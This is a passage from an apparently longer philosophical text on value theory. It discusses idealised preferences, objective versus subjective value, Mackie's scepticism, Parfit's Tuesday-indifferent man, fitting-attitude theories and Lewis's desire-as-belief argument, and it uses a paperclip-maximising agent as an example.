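- She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But some lives depend on ignorance. If she has already been an admiral and an opera singer, she can't find out what it is like to be a woman who has never left her village or wondered what lies beyond it.
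- She could forget each life before starting the next. She then experiences each one as its owner would, but she may judge the same life differently at different times, and we need some way to decide which judgement counts.

Adding more information doesn't solve the second problem, because all the judgements come from someone who knows what the life is like. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), also thinks the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". An adviser without those limits might have little in common with the person she advises.

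The argument doesn't show that we can never compare lives. One reader of *Against utilitarianism* imagines Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being attacked by angry baboons. Any sensible adviser would recommend Alice's day. Another reader suggests that when a person's informed selves disagree, the two lives are incomparable for her. We can represent this like the neighbour's indecision between forests and concerts, with one utility function for each informed self and a preference only where they all agree. Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's objection. Such a theory would have to say how much information is enough.

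David Enoch asks why a subjectivist should idealise preferences at all. In a 2005 passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, he points out that we check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to check. Similarly, if an agent's preferences determine what is valuable for her, it is unclear what error we would correct by considering what she would prefer if she were better informed.

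The pineapple case suggests a partial answer. The woman who has never tasted pineapple has an attitude to some vague idea of a fruit, and hardly any attitude to the taste itself, so tasting it gives her a preference she lacked rather than replacing a correct one. But this answer doesn't justify every change that full information might cause, such as Hubin's diner losing his appetite for tripe. The definition of subjective value avoids Enoch's question because it uses the preferences an agent actually has. We can also ask what she would prefer after tasting every fruit, as long as we don't confuse that ranking with her current one.

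### Whether whatever an agent wants is right

Suppose a large number of sadists on distant planets all want someone to suffer in a desert that none of them will ever see. Suffering in that desert has a high subjective value for each of them. This is a fact about the sadists, and it doesn't follow that anyone ought to bring the suffering about. That conclusion requires a further premise, such as that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Harsanyi's theory comes close to that premise, but he excluded antisocial preferences, and he needed some standard besides the preferences themselves to decide which to exclude.

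Lewis's views also show that someone can explain value in terms of attitudes without holding that people should do whatever produces the most value. Nolan explains that Lewis thought a rational agent maximises expected value by its own lights, yet called consequentialism "all wrong as everyday ethics". Nolan finds this combination strange but consistent. He points out that even a saint may prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, so a good person's utility function includes more than moral values.

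Yudkowsky avoids equating "right" with "whatever I want" in a different way. Later in 2008, he applied his distinction between one-place and two-place words to "right", and proposed that a speaker who uses the word refers to a fixed standard. Suppose the neighbour says that felling the forest would be wrong, and a hypnotist offers to make her want the ridge bare. If "right" meant "whatever I want at the time", the hypnotist could make felling right by changing what she wants. On Yudkowsky's proposal, she is referring to the standard she uses now, and by that standard felling would be just as wrong even if she came to like it.

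He uses Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth to explain the difference. On Twin Earth, the clear liquid that people call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ. There is water on Twin Earth if "water" means "whatever that clear liquid is around here", but not if it means H₂O. Similarly, we can let "right" refer to a different standard for each speaker, or fix one standard and apply it everywhere.

The second reading fits how the neighbour would choose. She judges each possible future by her present utility function, just as the worried mother did when she refused the pill. A future in which she is happy with a bare ridge scores badly, so she would turn the hypnotist away. The proposal also allows for moral mistakes, because she can misapply her standard or fail to see what it implies.

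On this view, if the sawmill owner says that felling some of the trees is right and the neighbour says that it isn't, they may be naming two different standards, so both could be correct. This is awkward, because most people in an argument like that think they are contradicting each other. Yudkowsky replies that humans largely share a standard, and that most moral disputes are about what it implies. That may be true of two villagers, but it is an empirical claim, and it gives Clippy no reason to stop making paperclips. The neighbour can truthfully say that turning the forest into paperclips would be wrong, and Clippy could agree that it would be wrong by her standard and still do it.

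## Objective value and how it differs

The neighbour may want to tell Clippy that turning the forest into paperclips would be bad whatever she, Clippy or anyone else prefers, and not just bad by her own standard. This is a claim about objective value, the value a state has independently of any agent's preferences. If it is true, there is a function G(*s*) that gives a state's value without taking an agent as a second argument. The neighbour's own utility function, once written down, also takes only a state, but her preferences make it the right function for her, whereas G would be the right function regardless of any agent's preferences.

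### Three senses of "objective"

People call value "objective" in at least three senses.

- It does not depend on anyone's preferences or other attitudes.
- Claims about it are true or false whatever anyone believes.
- It gives every agent a reason to act, including agents who don't care about it.

The definition above uses "objective" to mean not depending on attitudes. Subjective value does depend on attitudes, but claims about it are true or false whatever anyone believes, as the mayor found when he misjudged the sawmill owner. The table shows how far each of five claims would be objective if it were true.

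| Claim | Independent of attitudes | Independent of beliefs | Binding on every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felling is good for me because I think it is | No | No | No |
| A wooded ridge has a higher value for the neighbour than a bare one | No | Yes | No |
| Water is good for an oak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeping promises is good because anyone who reasoned well would choose to | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pain is bad, whatever anyone wants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

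Water helps an oak grow even if nobody wants it to, but this gives a logger no reason to water the tree. The claim about promises, by contrast, makes goodness depend on choice but still applies to everyone. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard calls views of this kind "rationalist". She contrasts them with subjectivism, which explains the goodness of ends by some psychological state, and with objectivism, for which her example is G. E. Moore.

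Whether something's value is objective is also a separate question from whether the thing exists in minds or outside them. A hedonist can hold that pleasure, which exists only in minds, is good whatever anyone prefers. Forests may have value only because people care about them, even though they exist outside minds.

### Good, and good for someone

"It is good that you came" seems to mean that something is good, full stop, which philosophers call good simpliciter. "It is good for him to talk to her" means only that something is good for a particular person. Neither means the same as "he prefers it". For example, whether it would be good simpliciter for the forest to outlive the neighbour is a separate question from whether she wants it to or whether it would be good for her.

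The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes a point-of-view theory of how good simpliciter and good for are related. On this theory, what is good for Jack is good from Jack's point of view, and what is good simpliciter is good from the point of view of the universe. It is hard to see what a point of view could be if both Jack and the universe have one, since Jack has experiences and interests and the universe as a whole has neither. Taking "the point of view of the universe" to mean the view of an impartial observer would not pick out a single view, because two of Harsanyi's observers could be equally impartial and still weigh the neighbour against the sawmill owner differently.

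On the adding-up theory, good simpliciter is the total of what is good for everyone. This requires a common unit of welfare and a list of whose good to count. The list is needed because we also call things good or bad for things that nobody would count, such as a tan line. Whether to count oaks is less obvious. Suppose that felling a wood would benefit each of 300 villagers by 2 units and harm each of 1,000 oaks by 1. The total is 600 if only people count and −400 if oaks count too. Most defenders of the theory would leave out the oaks because oaks feel nothing, but that reason depends on a view about what matters, which adding up welfare doesn't provide.

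Other philosophers do without one of the two notions. In *Natural History of the Good Selections*, taken from a book in progress, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good must be good for someone, and that this explains its goodness. Philippa Foot suggested that when people seem to call something good simpliciter, they mean that it is good for someone they haven't mentioned. Moore, by contrast, could make sense of "good for Jack" only as something good that Jack has, or something it is good that Jack has. That seems wrong, since escaping from the police can be good for a burglar even if it isn't good that he escapes.

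Korsgaard denies that anything can be good without being good for someone, but this doesn't make value subjective. Someone who agrees with her can still think that some things are good for people whatever they prefer. For example, an evening with friends may be good for a depressed man who prefers to stay in bed.

### Moore's isolation test

Moore thought some things are good in themselves, and in *Principia Ethica* he proposed to identify them by asking whether each thing would still be good if it existed entirely alone. A banknote fails this test because in a universe with nothing to buy, it is just a piece of paper. He also asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, even though nobody would benefit from its beauty. This conflicts with the view that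 everything good must be good for someone.

To find out whether the gardener cares about birds, the all-else-equal test compares gardens that differ only in their birds, whereas Moore's isolation test considers the birds without the rest of the garden. If her utility is *t* × *b*, birds alone are worth nothing to her, although she wants more of them in any garden with trees. Moore's doctrine of organic unities allows for such cases because it implies that a thing's value in isolation may differ from the value it adds to a larger whole.

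The test has a more serious problem as a way to find objective value. A person who performs it learns which of the two worlds she would rather have exist. If she chooses the beautiful one, that is good evidence that she has a basic desire for beauty, since nobody is there to enjoy it. But Clippy could perform the same test and choose a world full of unseen paperclips. To conclude that beauty is good regardless of what anyone prefers, Moore needs the further premise that her response detects objective value and Clippy's doesn't.

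### Korsgaard's two distinctions

People often use "intrinsic value" both for the value of things we want for their own sake and for the value that things have in themselves. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that we need two separate contrasts. One concerns how we value a thing, either as an end (final goods) or as a means (instrumental goods). The other concerns where its value comes from, either the thing itself (intrinsic goods) or something else (extrinsic goods).

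If we treat these two distinctions as one, everything good must be either good in itself or a mere means. Suppose a song is good only because people enjoy it. Its goodness then depends on something outside it, so we would have to call it a means to pleasure, like a pill that produced the same feeling. But people who love a song don't usually treat it that way. With Korsgaard's distinctions, we can call the song an end whose value comes from people's interest in it. According to Korsgaard, Moore and Kant both kept the two distinctions separate but disagreed about whether such extrinsically good ends exist. Moore thought that whatever is good as an end must be good in itself.

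*The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) gives further examples of extrinsically good ends. A dress may be valuable for its own sake because it belonged to Princess Diana, and a vase because it is the only one of its kind. An exact copy of the dress would not have the same value. Someone who agrees with Moore can reply that the value belongs to the fact that Diana's dress still exists. Her connection with the dress is part of that fact, so the value is intrinsic after all. But this reply saves Moore's view only by denying that we value the dress itself for its own sake.

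Korsgaard's distinctions also show that wanting something for its own sake doesn't establish that it has objective value. The neighbour wants the forest for its own sake, so it is an end for her, but the forest may not have value in itself. Its value may come entirely from people like her who care about it.

### From utility functions to scepticism

Some people think decision theory itself shows that there is no objective value. We can set out their argument as follows.

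1. An agent can have any coherent utility function.
2. Nothing in decision theory ranks one coherent utility function above another.
3. So no coherent utility function is more correct than another.
4. If states had objective value, a utility function that ranked them by that value would be more correct than one that reversed the ranking.
5. So no state has objective value.

Steps 1 and 2 describe decision theory fairly, as long as "can" in step 1 means only that the axioms allow it. Someone could question step 4, because a mother may be right to give her son's safety more weight than it has objectively. But the main gap is between steps 2 and 3. The axioms of probability similarly allow someone to be certain that the moon is made of cheese, and they don't rank his credences below an astronomer's if both are coherent, even though the moon is made of rock. Probability theory doesn't settle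 what the moon is made of because it is a theory of coherence, and decision theory doesn't settle what is worth wanting for the same reason.

So the argument needs another premise. There is no reason to believe that decision theory would include anything that made one utility function more correct than another, so a better premise is that nothing outside the theory makes one more correct either. Astronomers can point to moon rocks, and a sceptic can fairly ask what we could point to in the case of value. However, this premise is close to the sceptic's conclusion, so it needs its own argument. J. L. Mackie gave two in *Ethics* (1977).

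### Mackie on disagreement

Mackie's argument from disagreement starts from the fact that moral codes vary greatly between societies and periods. He didn't claim that disagreement alone shows that there is no truth to find, since scientists disagree too. But scientists usually disagree because they have too little evidence, while moral disagreements seem to come from people's different ways of life. Mackie thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, and not the other way round. If customs explain moral opinions this well, we don't need to suppose that people perceive objective values and that most people perceive them badly.

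A realist, someone who believes in objective value, can reply that much of this disagreement is about facts. Suppose one village forbids cutting down trees because its slopes are prone to landslides, and another on flat ground allows it. The villages have opposite rules but may both care about safety. Mackie anticipated this reply, but thought that people often condemn something because it strikes them as wrong, without applying any general principle that other societies share.

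Realists can also point out that self-interest distorts people's opinions about value more than their opinions about chemistry, so we should expect more disagreement about value even if there is a truth about it. And some judgements, such as that agony is bad for the person who suffers it, vary much less than marriage customs do. But we would also expect this agreement about agony if nearly everyone simply disliked it, so it doesn't settle whether agony is objectively bad.

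### Mackie on queerness

Mackie's other argument is that objective values would be "queer", meaning very strange. He thought that an objectively good end would, by its nature, lead anyone who recognised it to pursue it, whatever else they wanted. Nothing else we know of is like this. We would also need a special faculty to detect objective values, and an explanation of how an ordinary fact, such as that an act causes pain, makes the act wrong.

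Step 1 of the sceptic's argument supports Mackie here. If Clippy could know everything about the forest, including that destroying it would be objectively bad, and still want only paperclips, then recognising objective value doesn't move every agent. A realist can avoid the problem by dropping the part of Mackie's description that says it must. The badness of destroying the forest might give Clippy a reason to stop, even though Clippy is built so that the reason has no effect on it.

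Mackie would find a reason like that nearly as strange. The best-known reply is that we already accept such reasons for belief. If a hydrologist shows the neighbour good evidence that her cellar will flood, she has a reason to believe it, even if she would rather not. If reasons for belief don't depend on what a person wants, perhaps some reasons for action don't either. A sceptic has to say either that reasons for belief also depend on our aims, such as wanting to know the truth, or that they are an illusion too. Both are harder to accept than scepticism about value alone.

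Other realists identify goodness with an ordinary property, such as producing pleasure. This removes the strangeness, since we know how to detect pleasure, but it also makes it harder to see why goodness should matter to an agent who doesn't care about that property. Goodness would then be like the fact that water is good for oaks, which is objective but which a logger may ignore.

Mackie was sceptical about objective value, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that "good" is mistaken only when people use it without relation to any end. On his view, it can be true that a knife is good for cutting bread or that something serves a neighbour's ends.

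### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Derek Parfit argued for the opposite conclusion with an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday. He isn't confused about time or personal identity and doesn't think that Tuesday's pain will hurt less. Suppose he needs an operation, which would cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 1 unit on Wednesday. His utility is minus the total of his future pain on days other than Tuesday, so he chooses Tuesday's operation, which scores 0, over Wednesday's, which scores −1.

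Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. His preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and more information wouldn't change them. Parfit still thought they were plainly irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. If Parfit is right, a coherent and well-informed preference can still be mistaken, so the agent's own preferences aren't the only standard for judging it.

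In Parfit's version, the man does care about pain on a Tuesday while it is happening. He might therefore pay on Monday to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then pay on Tuesday morning to move it back. A subjectivist can criticise this pattern as incoherent over time without mentioning objective value. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that Sharon Street, who defends the man against the charge of irrationality, describes him as at war with himself. His earlier selves arrange for his Tuesday self to suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the arrangement.

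Street also considers a man, Indy, who never minds pain that falls on a Tuesday, even when the Tuesday comes. She asks us to imagine his Tuesdays in detail. He feels the pain but remains calm, rather like a monk who walks over hot coals. If he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, it seems reasonable for him to book his operations then.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that this changes the example. If Indy woke in a dungeon with no idea of the date, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences may therefore track how pain feels to him rather than the name of the day. To restore the original question, we have to make the experiences exactly alike. Suppose a machine can give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, while convincing him that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday,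 he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy to defend the man in Parfit's example. But Street can still reply that a man who chose the machine on Tuesday would be extremely strange without making any mistake. We find his choice horrifying because we care about suffering on every day of the week. Someone who thinks all reasons come from an agent's own attitudes can accept that the man has no reason to choose Wednesday, although few people will find this easy to believe.

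The example also doesn't show that pain is bad, because we could criticise the man using only a rule against arbitrary distinctions in what one cares about. Someone who was indifferent to his future pain on every day of the week would comply with that rule. To criticise him too, we need the stronger claim that pain itself gives him a reason to avoid it.

### What it is fitting to value

The fitting-attitude view explains what kind of mistake such a person might be making. On this view, a thing is valuable if, and because, it is fitting to value it. An admirable person is one who merits admiration, and a desirable state is one that merits desire. Someone who wants agony desires something that doesn't merit desire. Franz Brentano proposed a version of the view in 1889, and T. M. Scanlon revived interest in it in 1998.

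The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* places the fitting-attitude view between two others. Moore thought that goodness is basic and that we can't explain it in other terms. Subjectivists such as Lewis explain it by how people respond, or would respond, under conditions we can describe without using words like "ought". The fitting-attitude view explains it by the responses a thing merits. On this view, a brave act can merit admiration even if nobody would ever admire it, so its value doesn't depend on anyone's having that attitude, but we still explain its being admirable in terms of admiration.

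Some people doubt that anything is good simpliciter. The philosopher Peter Geach, for example, thought we can understand "a good knife" or "a good toaster", but not "good" by itself. A defender of the fitting-attitude view can reply that a good state is one that it is fitting for anyone to value, and Geach gave no reason to doubt that attitudes can be fitting. The view also explains why value seems to call for a response, since on this view to be valuable is to merit one. Mackie could still ask what makes a response fitting, and he might find facts about fittingness as strange as the facts about value they replace.

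A natural objection is that the view reverses the order of explanation, because we admire people for being admirable. The philosopher A. C. Ewing answered that we admire people for particular qualities, such as courage. The courage makes admiration fitting, and we don't have to judge first that the person is good.

A harder problem arises if "fitting to value" means that there are reasons to value the thing. Roger Crisp imagines an evil demon who will inflict severe pain on someone unless she prefers a saucer of mud. She has an excellent reason to prefer it, but the mud isn't valuable in itself. In Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's version, the demon demands that we admire him. His threat gives us a strong reason to do so, but it doesn't make him admirable.

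The problem also arises without demons. Suppose a hedonist thinks only pleasure is valuable for its own sake, but notices that people enjoy life more when they also value knowledge for its own sake. She then has a reason to value knowledge that way. If reasons to value something made it valuable, her hedonism would be self-contradictory, and a definition of value shouldn't refute hedonism so easily.

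Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen examine several ways to exclude the wrong kind of reason.

- We could count only reasons that come from the object, and not those that come from the benefits of having the attitude. But the demon's readiness to punish us is a real feature of the demon.
- We could count only features that don't involve the object's relations to other things. This excludes the threat, but also excludes the history of Diana's dress.
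- We could say that a threat gives us a reason to try to admire the demon, or to want to, but not to admire him. Parfit and Allan Gibbard take this line. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that if useful effects give us reasons to act, they should also give us reasons to have attitudes.
- We could require that the reason also be what we admire the demon for. This works in most cases, since we would normally admire someone for courage and not for a threat, but they think it fails in some special ones.

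Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way avoid the problem by treating fittingness as more basic than reasons. They can accept that the demon's threat makes it wise to admire him but deny that he merits admiration. Cosker Rowland (2017) reports in *Reasons or fittingness first* that they also argue that only their view explains why something can be a reason for a response only if we could respond on that basis. Their view seems the best answer to the demon case, but if we can't explain fittingness in terms of reasons, we have to rely on our sense of what merits what, and the man who ignores Tuesdays may not share it.

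### Whether a preference could be a belief about value

Suppose that when the neighbour prefers a wooded ridge, she is just more confident that it is objectively good. Her utility function would then represent her beliefs about objective value. If every rational agent's desires had to match such beliefs, a rational Clippy could want paperclips only if it believed they were good, and we might hope to persuade it that they aren't.

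This is the desire-as-belief thesis, which Lewis argued against in 1988 and 1996. If A° is the proposition that A is good, then according to the thesis, U(A) = Cr(A°) for every rational agent. Lewis also assumed that learning A doesn't change how much the agent desires A. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) calls this the invariance requirement. Together, the thesis and this assumption imply that A and A° are always independent, but new evidence can make them dependent.

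Such evidence can be artificial, like the news that A and A° aren't both true, but ordinary evidence can have the same effect. Suppose the neighbour's brother emigrated years ago and doesn't know whether the ridge is still wooded. He then reads that, if the ridge is bare, its soil is probably washing into the village. This makes him more confident that trees would be good if the ridge is bare.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
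|---|---|---|
| Wooded, and trees are good there | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wooded, and trees aren't good there | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bare, and trees would be good there | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bare, and trees wouldn't be good there | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Before he reads about the soil, his credence that trees are good on the ridge is 0.5, both unconditionally and given that the ridge is wooded. Afterwards, his unconditional credence is 0.6, but his credence given that the ridge is wooded is still 0.5. By the thesis, his desire for a wooded ridge is now 0.6 and would fall to 0.5 if he learned that the ridge is wooded. But by the invariance requirement, learning this can't change his desire.

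Hájek and Pettit point out that requiring desire only to be close to the credence, or proportional to it, wouldn't help, because changes in evidence can drive the two far apart. Lewis concluded that we have to give up either the thesis or the standard rules for learning from evidence, and he thought we should give up the thesis.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and List defend the thesis by separating plain facts from facts about value. They describe each possible world as a pair, with one part for the plain facts and another for what is good. They suppose that the agent treats the two parts as independent, so that the probability of each pair is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If A is purely about plain facts and A° is purely about value, learning plain facts leaves them independent. The thesis and the invariance requirement can then both hold, before and after the agent learns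 such facts. Lewis's difficult evidence, that A and A° aren't both true, mixes the two kinds of fact.

The emigrant's evidence seems to be a plain fact about soil, yet it caused trouble because "the ridge is wooded" leaves the condition of the soil open. Whether trees are good there therefore depends partly on plain facts. Once we describe the ridge completely, including its soil, whether that state is good depends only on facts about value. Bradley and List therefore think the most defensible form of the thesis applies only to complete descriptions of the plain facts. An agent's utility for a less specific proposition can differ from its credence that the proposition is good.

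Even so, some evidence may bear on both kinds of fact. Suppose a friend whose moral judgement the emigrant trusts says only that the ridge is now as it ought to be. Learning what the ridge is like would then also teach him something about what is good. Bradley and List reply that in such cases we should drop the invariance requirement. If the truth of A is evidence about whether A is good, it is no surprise that learning A changes how much the agent desires it. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

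This seems right as a reply to the charge of contradiction, and it fits the earlier objection that the invariance requirement conflicts with Jeffrey's decision theory. But the simple equation is also at fault for treating goodness as all or nothing. Suppose the emigrant is certain that one state is slightly good, and believes that another has a 90 per cent chance of being wonderful and a 10 per cent chance of being neutral. The equation implies that he must desire the slightly good state more. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness, without using the invariance requirement. Broome's principle that desire should match expected goodness avoids this fault because it allows degrees of goodness.

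Alex Byrne and Hájek argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that an opponent of Hume can escape Lewis's result by adopting a version of causal decision theory, or by saying that the result applies only to extremely idealised agents. The second option would allow ordinary people's desires to match their beliefs about goodness, but the opponent would have to give up the claim that perfect rationality requires this match.

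Hájek and Pettit question Lewis's assumption that A° is the same proposition for every agent and at every time. They suggest that what "good" refers to may depend partly on the speaker's state of mind, much as what "here" refers to depends on the speaker's location. When the emigrant's credences change, the proposition that his desire has to match can change too. Lewis's proof then fails, because it compares the emigrant's new desire with the old proposition.

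Lewis thought this was too easy, because for almost any desire we can find some proposition in which the agent's credence equals the strength of the desire, and that proposition need not mean that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that their version is not trivial if a serious theory of "good" or "right" determines how the proposition changes, and that several such theories exist. But their reply no longer links desire to a single objective standard. If "good" depends on the speaker's attitudes, the neighbour and the sawmill owner could each desire exactly what they believe to be good while believing different propositions about the ridge.

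The thesis that desires are beliefs about what is objectively good would link desire to an objective standard, but it wouldn't show that anything meets that standard. Mackie, who denied that anything is objectively good, could agree that everyone who wants something believes it is objectively good, and conclude that they are all mistaken. Realists, who hold that some things are objectively good, don't need the thesis. An addict who knows that staying clean would be better but wants the drug more is a problem for the thesis, but not for realism.
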